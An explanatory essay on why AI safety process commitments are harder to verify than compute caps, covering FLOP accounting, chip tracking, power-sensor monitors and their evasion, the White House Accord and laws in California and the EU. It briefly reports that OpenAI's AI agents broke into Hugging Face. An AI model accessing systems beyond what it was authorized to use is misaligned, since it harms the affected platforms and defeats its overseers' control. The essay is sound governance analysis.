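# Why process-based AI safety standards are harder to verify than compute caps

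## What compute caps and process standards ask of an AI developer

Companies and governments that want to make AI development safer can agree to compute caps or process standards. A compute cap limits the computation used to train a model, or the computing hardware each party holds. A process standard commits a developer to test its models properly, limit the harm they can do, keep its systems secure, and run itself so that staff who see a danger speak up and get an answer. Either kind of agreement is of little use to the other parties unless they can tell whether the developer is keeping it, and an amount of computation is easier to check than the quality of a developer's work.

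### Compute and what a cap limits

A chatbot or similar AI model acquires its abilities in a training run, in which computers process an enormous quantity of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its outputs. "Compute" is the arithmetic this requires, and also the arithmetic a finished model needs when people use it. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One operation is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals, and large training runs take so many that people write the totals as powers of ten.

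Anyone can estimate a run's compute from the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the length of the run. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the chips average 40% of that speed. A hundred days is about 8.6 million seconds, so the run takes about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per run, the developer would have to stop after 29 days. A cap on holdings would instead limit how many chips the developer could have, but the developer could still use all of them for one very long run.

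Neither form of cap regulates the developer's conduct. A company under a cap can still skip safety tests, and it can use better training methods to get a more capable model from the same number of operations. A cap limits only one input to capability. Caps of this kind are so far only proposals, such as the global treaty that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil put forward in 2023.

Compute appeals to people who draft agreements because it is physical. *Verification of Frontier AI*, by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, gives five reasons for starting there. Frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) require compute, and the amount used to train them has doubled about every six months for a decade. Large-scale training fills data centres, which are hard to hide. Suppliers can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms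 can be copied freely. Operations and hardware can be measured. Few companies have the means to take part, and a single manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The board also warns of difficulties, such as developers renting data-centre capacity in another country to get round checks that depend on where the chips are.

### Four families of process commitment

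Process commitments fall into four families, and companies have already made promises in each.

Evaluation quality comes first because most of the others depend on it. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and its worth depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. A careless test can make a dangerous model look as safe as a harmless one that was tested thoroughly. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails, in areas including misuse. The promise covers only generative models "overall more powerful" than the company's most advanced one at the time. Even deciding which models need testing therefore requires a judgement about how powerful they are, and the company is best placed to make it.

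Safeguards limit harm from a model in use by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring for abuse. At the AI Seoul Summit (2024), companies committed to assess and monitor whether their mitigations are adequate, and to add more where necessary to keep risks below thresholds they have defined in advance. A verifier could easily check whether a filter exists, but would also have to judge whether it is good enough, which depends on how hard someone has tried to get past it.

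A developer has to protect the model's weights from intruders, since anyone who copies the weights has the model. It also has to keep the model out of systems that the model isn't authorized to access. This second problem became pressing once developers began to deploy AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and network access. The signatories of the White House Accord of September 2026 promised that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

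Safety culture is the hardest of the four to pin down. The term covers the shared habits that decide whether people in an organisation raise safety concerns and whether anyone acts on them. The closest commitment from the AI Seoul Summit is to maintain internal accountability and governance frameworks and to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to safety. A company can do all of this on paper and still ignore its staff, which an organisation chart would not show. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* relays a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI disregarded employees' worries about the cybersecurity of its models months before its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Executives had called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security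 checks.

### What it means to verify a promise

Verification is the gathering of evidence on whether a party complies. A signatory first makes a declaration, for example that its latest training run took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or that it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons before releasing it. A verifier (a rival, an auditor, a public institute or a treaty body) then checks the declaration against evidence that the signatory does not wholly control. The verifier reaches a finding, which may be that the evidence is inconclusive. Enforcement begins only after the finding, when somebody decides the penalty for a breach.

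An agreement can fail because parties detect a breach but lack the will to respond, or because they are ready to respond but never learn of the breach. The second failure is the one at issue with process standards. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, verification detects non-compliance, deters parties who expect detection, and lets an honest party show that it is complying. The board lists several ways to get evidence, including audits by people, records that are difficult to falsify, hardware that attests to what it has computed, and legal protection for employees who report what they have seen. It also observes that laws in several places have developers report on themselves, and that such reports do not replace outside oversight.

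Rivals need all this because they lose ground when they show restraint. A month of extra testing is a month in which a competitor may ship, and a developer that holds back a model gives up revenue and sometimes staff. The Oxford researcher Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that industry-wide safety rules require robust evidence of compliance so that nobody can break them in secret for competitive advantage. Suppose that, compared with having no agreement, losing ground to a secret cheat is three times as bad for a developer as mutual restraint is good. The developer then does better inside the agreement only if it puts the chance that its rival complies above 75%. Competitors seldom trust each other that much without evidence. This calculation also understates the difficulty, because it leaves out the temptation to cheat on a rival who complies.

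Harack compares the problem as a whole to arms control, where the facts are sensitive and the parties have reason to obscure them. States fear exposing weaknesses in their military and industrial systems, and companies fear that competitors will learn the insights their lead depends on. An honest signatory may therefore resist inspection as firmly as a dishonest one, so a verifier can infer little from a refusal alone.

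### The White House Accord

The most prominent process agreement now in place is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The two terms for now mean the same thing in US law, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, so the accord's title does not mean that it deals with machines beyond human ability.

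The text is one page long. It commits each company to four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*:

1. The company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being, roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they include the promise about hacking quoted above.
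2. It empowers an internal team to make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses the same thing from outside.
4. It designates an independent committee of its board of directors, which receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditors and sees to it that the company deals with what they find.

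The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord is entirely a process agreement. Its four layers contain no numbers, and it neither limits compute nor sets a level of risk. The phrase "operating as intended" refers to the company's own intentions, so a developer with modest controls that work exactly as designed could receive a clean report, while one with ambitious controls that sometimes fail could receive a worse one.

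The accord is voluntary. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes it as not legally enforceable and notes that other executives, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Trump told reporters he was leaving the companies to police themselves because the models are very complex and hard for an outsider to get into. The accord may still acquire some legal weight, since Arnold & Porter points out that voluntary promises can, over time, shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

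The third layer, the only one that involves outsiders, has a larger gap. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it leaves open who qualifies to carry out an assessment, what independence requires and how an auditor should handle conflicts of interest. She gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report. If the same firm helped to design the controls, its objectivity is in doubt, and if the main risks lay outside the scope, customers may mistake a limited finding for a general endorsement. Two companies could therefore meet the same clause with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells AI assurance, so she stands to gain from stricter rules, but she is correct that the accord contains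 none of those definitions. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the same trade, warns that without rules, auditors who do the work properly lose business to those who do not.

The companies have since accepted some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after the companies met officials on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the signatories would form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. Outsiders could confirm most of these milestones, such as the hiring of an auditor, from a few public statements. Meeting the December deadline would not show whether the auditor saw enough to form an opinion.

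### Laws that use both kinds of rule

Laws in California and the European Union use compute thresholds without capping compute. Developers may legally exceed the thresholds, but the amount of compute used to develop a model helps determine which developers each law covers, and the duties it imposes on them are mostly about process.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, also exceeds $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their unreleased weights, and ensure internally that they apply these measures. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about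 their compliance with that framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who warn of serious dangers.

The EU AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Providers can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The hypothetical run of 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP described earlier would subject its developer to the European duties but not the Californian ones.

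Compute suits this gatekeeping role because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can ask for the figures behind the estimate. It is a crude measure of danger, though, and a fixed threshold becomes outdated. If the compute behind frontier models keeps doubling every six months, the largest runs grow tenfold in about 20 months, and the threshold soon covers models far behind the frontier. The Commission can amend its threshold for this reason. Still, whether a model crossed 10²⁵ FLOP is a question of fact, while judging whether its evaluation was state of the art or its cybersecurity adequate requires a standard of comparison, an expert to apply it, and probably a good deal of the company's internal material.

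That difference is why we should expect process standards to be harder to verify, but how much harder is open to dispute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists compliance with safety evaluation and mitigation protocols, along with the amount of compute, among the things verifiers can check now or in the near future. The same brief warns that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even for the people who built them. The two statements are compatible if following a protocol means that certain steps took place. They are harder to reconcile if developers promise that the steps were good enough to reveal a danger or prevent a harm, and a rival making concessions wants to rely on this stronger promise. If confirming it requires inspectors to have access to the developer's offices and systems, then a process agreement can require only what its signatories are willing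 to have inspected.

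## How to check a compute cap

A compute cap calls for inspection too, but most of what an inspector has to establish is a count. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, break the job into four subgoals. The verifier has to confirm that:

1. the signatory's declaration is accurate, so that it really did the computing it describes;
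2. the declared computing obeys the rules;
3. the signatory did no other large-scale computing on the chips it declared;
4. the signatory has no other large collection of chips.

If all four statements are true, all of the signatory's large-scale computing complies. "Large-scale" here means what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. A signatory that wants to cheat will do it where detection is least likely, so the check is about as strong as its weakest part.

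The same framework works for any rule that drafters can restate as a rule about models, data or code, but a cap simplifies it. To check declared computing against a cap, the verifier adds up the operations and compares the total with the limit. A cap on chip holdings is simpler still. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier needs only a declaration of the chips the signatory owns and a search for any it left out, because what the chips do doesn't matter. A list of chips also reveals less than a record of training runs, which would contain the algorithms and weights that rivals most want. A cap on individual training runs, however, requires all four subgoals.

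### From a cap to a number of chips

The check begins with a declaration. The signatory lists its data centres and the chips in them, and reports the compute it used for each large training run. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of how much compute cloud companies provide to each customer, writes out the same calculation that gave the 10,000-chip run its 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP:

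compute = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Rearranging the formula turns a cap into a limit on the number of chips. Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP per run and each chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). About 32,000 chips would reach the cap in that time.

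Utilisation is the figure most open to dispute, and an error in it changes the compute estimate in proportion. If the verifier assumes 40% and the chips reach 50%, 32,000 chips perform 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a quarter over the cap. At 60% they perform 1.5 times the cap, and at 100%, the most any chip can reach, they perform 2.5 times the cap. A verifier that does not trust the signatory's efficiency claims can therefore allow 12,900 chips for 90 days and know that the run stays within the limit. That would be harsh on an honest developer, since utilisation of around 50% is already common in training, according to Baker and colleagues, and nobody gets close to 100%. But anyone can calculate this bound, whereas no similar bound limits how far a careless evaluation can understate what a model can do.

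The parties also have to define what they are counting. Developers often recompute intermediate results because fetching them from memory would be slower, so the chips perform more operations than the model strictly requires. If a run needs 9 × 10²⁵ distinct operations and repeats a fifth of them, the chips perform 1.08 × 10²⁶, so whether the run exceeds the cap depends on the definition. Chips also run faster with less precise numbers, so the agreement has to specify which type of operation counts. It also has to specify whether further training after the main run counts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for international agreements and finds one that sets a separate, much lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for this later stage. Drafters can settle all of these questions in advance, and two honest people with the same records should then arrive at the same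 total.

### Confirming the declared chips

Chips suit this kind of accounting because they are both physical and specialised. Baker and colleagues contrast them with electricity and water, which have so many other uses that tracing them would intrude on people who have nothing to do with AI. Large numbers of high-end AI chips are housed in data centres and used for little besides AI.

AI chips also come from very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, note that TSMC has a near-monopoly on advanced chips, only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. A verifier can therefore follow chips from the factory and compare the manufacturer's figures with the signatory's. To cheat at this stage, a signatory would usually need either help from a supplier,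 shipper or customs office, or chips it acquired before the tracking began.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes locating chips its first policy goal. It favours tracking chips through the supply chain over trying to discover secret data centres, partly because several data centres can work together as one. Inspectors could start almost at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips, and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. MIRI's *Summary* of the report suggests the START nuclear weapons treaty as a model for these visits. After that, inspectors could trace a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction, since the sample is likely to include some of the chips if a signatory diverts thousands of them.

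Remote checks would reduce how much inspectors need to travel. A chip can answer signals from servers at known locations, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Since signals cannot travel faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most about 300 kilometres from the server. However, the chip signs its answer with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can answer from somewhere else. MIRI warns that current chips are not built to withstand a well-resourced attacker who tries to extract it.

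The United States may require location tracking for exported advanced chips to stop smuggling, and a treaty body could use the same technology. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that in 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require this tracking, and that senators put a companion version into their annual defence bill.

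### Accounting for what the chips did

Once a verifier knows where the chips are, it still has to find out what they computed. Scher and Thiergart's second goal is to rule out a large training run at known sites. They would first set aside sites that could not support one, then have the remaining sites keep a register of their work and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

Some of these records already exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists what cloud companies collect for commercial reasons, including chip-hours, chip types, power draw and network use. A provider could track a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. This works when the provider is independent of the developer. A developer with its own data centres keeps its own records, so the verifier has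 to check them against other evidence.

One check is to repeat part of the training. The developer hands over the code, data and intermediate results, and trusted computers rerun randomly chosen segments to test whether the results roughly match. Baker and colleagues would do this in a small secure cluster that both sides control, so that the verifier gets an answer without taking away the developer's secrets. They acknowledge that a signatory might fabricate results that pass the test, and that researchers need to develop further tests to prevent this.

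The verifier can also compare the declared work with the total work the chips could have done. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example run for 69 million chip-hours over 90 days. The developer declares one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and rerunning samples of it confirms the figure. If the verifier assumes that a competent developer reaches 50% utilisation, the run should have taken only 56 million chip-hours, which leaves 14 million unexplained. At 50% utilisation, those hours are enough for a secret run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer may have done secret work, or it may have reached only 40% utilisation on the declared run.

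A verifier would miss real violations if its assumption about utilisation were too generous, and would accuse honest developers if the assumption were too strict. Baker and colleagues propose using physical evidence to reduce this uncertainty. Power meters give a rough estimate of the number of operations, and the detailed pattern of power use over time can show whether a declared task accounts for the chips' activity in a given hour. If doubt remains, the verifier can ask for an explanation, look more closely at the site, or in an extreme case demand that the chips stop while it investigates.

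In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log all its computing in chip-hours, sorted by purpose. They argue that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, though they have not measured this. If the 6% is a share of everything a company computes, the error for a company with a million chips would equal the work of 60,000 chips, enough for a run at the 10²⁶ cap about every seven weeks. Because the cap is fixed while the error grows with the size of the company, the same audit protects the agreement less well against the biggest companies.

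Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction on the inputs to AI research depends on this accounting, including rules that never mention compute, such as a delay before a company uses a new model internally. Without it, a developer could break such a rule on unmonitored chips. If he is right, some process commitments are at least as hard to verify as a compute cap, because the verifier must do the accounting and also judge the process.

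### Which tools exist

Baker and colleagues group the possible sources of evidence into six layers. Each layer could in principle complete all four subgoals alone, so a verifier that combines several is protected if one fails.

| Layer | What the verifier gets | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Some chips have early versions, which attackers can probably defeat |
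| Taps on the network between chips | A sample of the data that chips exchange | Research stage; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Physical measurements to compare with declared work | Research stage; the sensors can be simple, but interpreting them is hard |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Usable soon; reliability unclear |
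| Interviews with personnel | Answers that inspectors can compare | Usable soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Information that states gather for themselves | Already in use; other parties cannot easily check it |

So only the three layers that depend on people are available at short notice. Their value varies with how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

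The technical layers would provide stronger evidence, but they are not ready. Security features in current chips have a poor record. According to an Intel report cited by Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the security technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. Flaws in the hardware itself usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

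Separate devices avoid some of this trouble, because engineers can add them to existing chips and design them for security alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure processor beside each AI chip that would count the operations behind every intermediate result and issue the count as a verifiable receipt. Adding up the receipts from the start of training, without counting any work twice, would give the total for the finished model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a less demanding scheme, in which the verifier would record a cryptographic fingerprint and a time for all data entering or leaving a data centre, and the operator would later have to show that its declared work matches these records. Neither scheme is in operation, and the fingerprinting method explicitly excludes chips that the verifier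 does not know about.

The most encouraging experiment so far used a sensor. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of electric current from AI hardware as it idled, trained a model, or ran a finished one, using a coil that measures current from outside the cable. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted activity alone, so that anything unfamiliar would trigger an alarm, and then tried five ways of disguising prohibited training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which he interleaved training with permitted work, typically within three seconds.

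In Kimpson's experiment, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 32,000 chips produced false alarms at a similar rate, inspectors would face thousands an hour and would need a way to combine readings. If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording what permitted work looks like, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a fault. The permitted work in the experiment also consisted only of idling and running a model. A data centre with a wider range of customers would be harder to monitor because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate simulation.

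### Searching for undeclared chips

Even perfect monitoring of declared chips is worth little if the signatory has undeclared ones. Some evidence of undeclared chips doesn't depend on the signatory's own reports. A large data centre has unusual cooling equipment and a heavy, steady demand for electricity, and it leaves traces in permits, invoices and satellite images. The signatory can try to conceal these traces but can't avoid creating them, whereas a company can choose not to record a failed safety test.

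Koopmanschap and Barten find that data centres are harder to detect the smaller they are. A facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for its building. In an analysis by Joshua Clymer, a classifier that used satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. A facility of 1,000 chips has cooling equipment similar to that of a hospital or hotel, and one of 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records also become less useful for small data centres, because millions of other commercial customers have similar power demand.

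Combining these figures with the formula shows that the level of the cap largely decides whether outsiders could find a secret run. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. With the same chips and utilisation as before, a 90-day run at each level would look like this:

| Cap (FLOP) | Chips for 90 days | Power draw | Visible to satellites if nobody hides it? |
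|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 320 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | Unreliably |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.3 MW | No |

A cheat willing to wait could do better than the table suggests, because 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 290 days. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of facilities that nobody had tried to hide. They think a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than published research suggests.

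Sales records help limit how many chips could be missing. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That limit is useful, but it is about thirty times the number of chips in the 10²⁶ example. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house only 15% of the chips. An agreement would therefore have to begin with an inventory of the chips signatories already have. Because signatories would declare these chips themselves, they could leave some out. Chips made after the inventory would be much easier to track.

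### What can go wrong even with good inspectors

A treaty that monitors large data centres gives cheaters a reason to use small ones. Scher and Thiergart worry about training runs distributed over many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Seven such sites would hold enough chips for the 10²⁶ run. Because distributed training is improving, they think verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Monitoring smaller data centres adds sites to inspect and brings in more operators with no interest in frontier AI.

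Hardware that serves customers is another difficulty, because most chips that run finished models can also train new ones. A signatory could hold far more chips than it needs for training and claim that the rest serve users. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how quickly data can move between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data rapidly among themselves but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection would be enough to send text to users but not to train efficiently across many groups. They expect this to require only minor changes to existing technology, and physical access to check that nobody removes the limit. MIRI also suggests chips that can run models but cannot train them. Manufacturers would have to design these for the purpose, because a determined state might manage to train on today's specialised chips.

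Even if everyone obeys a fixed cap, it allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less compute. The rate is uncertain. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer at the 10²⁶ FLOP cap can build what would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. If the halving takes two years, the figure is 2.8 × 10²⁶. To hold capability steady under the faster rate, the parties would have to lower the cap to 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP within three years. A 90-day run at that level needs about 4,000 chips and 4 megawatts, which is too small for satellites to find reliably. Lowering a cap to hold capability steady can therefore make it hard to check, even if it was easy to check at first. Better chips make this worse by fitting the same compute into fewer buildings.

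Monitoring chips also cannot stop the research that produces better methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a signatory could develop these methods in small secret data centres and then use them in a large training run on monitored chips. Baker and colleagues conclude that limiting compute cannot hold back a particular capability indefinitely. They see the role of verification as overseeing the frontier, so that others have time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

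Even full compliance with a compute cap does not show that any model is safe. Training compute is an imperfect proxy even for a model's capabilities, as MIRI notes, and signatories can still skip safety tests. Parties who want assurance about safety have to write separate commitments that a verifier can test.

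## How to write a safety commitment that can be checked

A compute cap comes with most of what a verifier needs, and a promise about safety work usually doesn't. Before signing either, a party can put five questions to the wording:

1. Is there an object to examine, such as a machine, a file or a record?
2. Is there a unit in which to measure it?
3. Is there a threshold that separates compliance from a breach?
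4. Is there a trace that doesn't depend on the signatory's own account?
5. Would both sides read the same result the same way?

The table applies them to a cap and to a typical promise about testing.

| | "No training run above 10²⁶ FLOP" | "Evaluate models adequately before release" |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Chips, data centres, records of the run | The model, and test records if the developer kept them |
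| Unit | FLOP, once the parties agree which operations count | None for adequacy; hours, tests and scores measure other things |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ | None |
| Independent trace | Chip sales, power use, heat, satellite images | Very little, since a test that nobody ran leaves nothing behind |
| Shared reading | Yes, within the error in estimating utilisation | Unlikely, because competent testers disagree about how much is enough |

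The cap has weak points too, but better instruments and more careful drafting can reduce them, whereas no instrument measures whether a safety process is adequate. Other technical quantities are also harder to measure or predict than compute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that a model's architecture is hard to quantify, that there is no standard measure of training data quality, and that a model's abilities are hard to predict before training.

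A numerical commitment can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the Claude developer's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In February 2026, a model crossed that threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the rate of improvement. In July the company revised the threshold again to specify that a model doesn't cross it by greatly speeding up research if something else keeps overall progress level. In Version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company needed two revisions in under five months to establish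 what its own wording meant, and a rival would have had less information for interpreting it.

The opposite problem is a precise duty attached to a vague category. In August 2026, the US government and leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework under which companies can submit a model for government review for up to 30 days before release. The 30-day limit is easy to check, but it is less clear which models the framework covers. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", the terms that reportedly decide this. The government also does not plan to publish the text, so outsiders can't ask the five questions about it.

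Even a test that everyone accepts can produce a result that nobody knows how to interpret. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Scholefield and colleagues relay the researcher Luca Righetti's more general point that a model failing a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one passing it is not necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice build a weapon.

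Drafters can remove some of this ambiguity by deciding in advance who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil, who proposed the global compute cap, want developers to supply positive evidence that it is safe. An inconclusive result would allow a release under Righetti's assumption and block it under Miotti and Wasil's requirement. Either rule lets the verifier reach a definite finding without further inspection.

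### Act, quality and effect

Suppose a developer promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon. The promise could mean that the developer runs the tests (an act), that it runs them well enough to find the ability if it is there (quality), or that its testing prevents people who want to build such a weapon from getting the model's help (an effect). Rivals and the public care about the effect, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

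Each test runs on particular computers at a particular time, uses a particular version of the model, and produces logs. A verifier can compare the logs with computing records and rerun a few tests to see whether the results match. A determined cheat could fabricate the records, but would have to make them agree with each other and with the reruns.

The same logs are much weaker evidence of the testing's quality. They show what the testers tried, but not what they would have found with more effort. To judge that, the verifier has to run a better test or rely on an expert's opinion of what one would have shown. Experts may disagree, and the developer can usually find one who is satisfied.

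Showing that testing had an effect requires a comparison with the same release without the testing, which never happened. Disasters are also rare, so their absence is weak evidence that the safeguards are good. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year with poor safeguards and 0.1% with good ones. Three years without a catastrophe are then 97% likely with poor safeguards and 99.7% likely with good ones. After those three years, a verifier who began 50% confident that the safeguards were good would be only 50.7% confident. Less severe misuse happens more often and would be more informative, but it may not test the same safeguards.

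Companies tend to let outsiders check the easiest of these. About once a year, Anthropic has a third party review whether it followed the main procedures in its policy, and the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Separately, outside experts review the quality of the reasoning in its Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models. The February version of the policy required this expert review only if Anthropic concluded that a model was "highly capable" and that it had significantly redacted the public report. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has also been able to request an expert review.

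### Rewriting a vague promise

The simplest response would be to promise only things that a verifier can count, and leave the rest out. But a great deal of the danger depends on work that is hard to count. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, who is Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developer put in place and how it tested them. Drafters therefore have to see how much of a promise like "evaluate models adequately before release" they can turn into checkable duties. They can replace it piece by piece, here with numbers chosen for illustration:

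1. "Models" becomes every model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and every modified version of it that the developer puts into use. The verifier can now tell which models the duty covers.
2. "Before release" becomes at least 30 days before anyone outside the testing team uses the model. This includes the developer's own staff, since otherwise the company could use an untested model internally for months.
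3. "Evaluate" becomes running a named set of tests with the safeguards switched off, a fixed number of attempts at each task and specified software tools. The developer also spends at least 1% as much compute on elicitation as it spent on training.
4. "Adequately" becomes a rule about results. If the model completes more than 20% of the tasks in any area, the developer withholds it until an outside tester has spent 200 hours failing to get the same help with the safeguards on.
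5. To create a trace, the developer gives the verifier a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. The verifier checks that the tested model and the released model have the same fingerprint, and reruns a random tenth of the tests.
6. To fix the reading, a missing log or a rerun outside an agreed margin counts as a breach, and a score too uncertain to place on either side of 20% counts as above it.

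The new version does much better on all five questions. The verifier can even check the compute used for elicitation with the same methods used to check a cap. For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, 1% is 10²⁴ FLOP, which would occupy about 960 of the chips from the earlier examples for 30 days.

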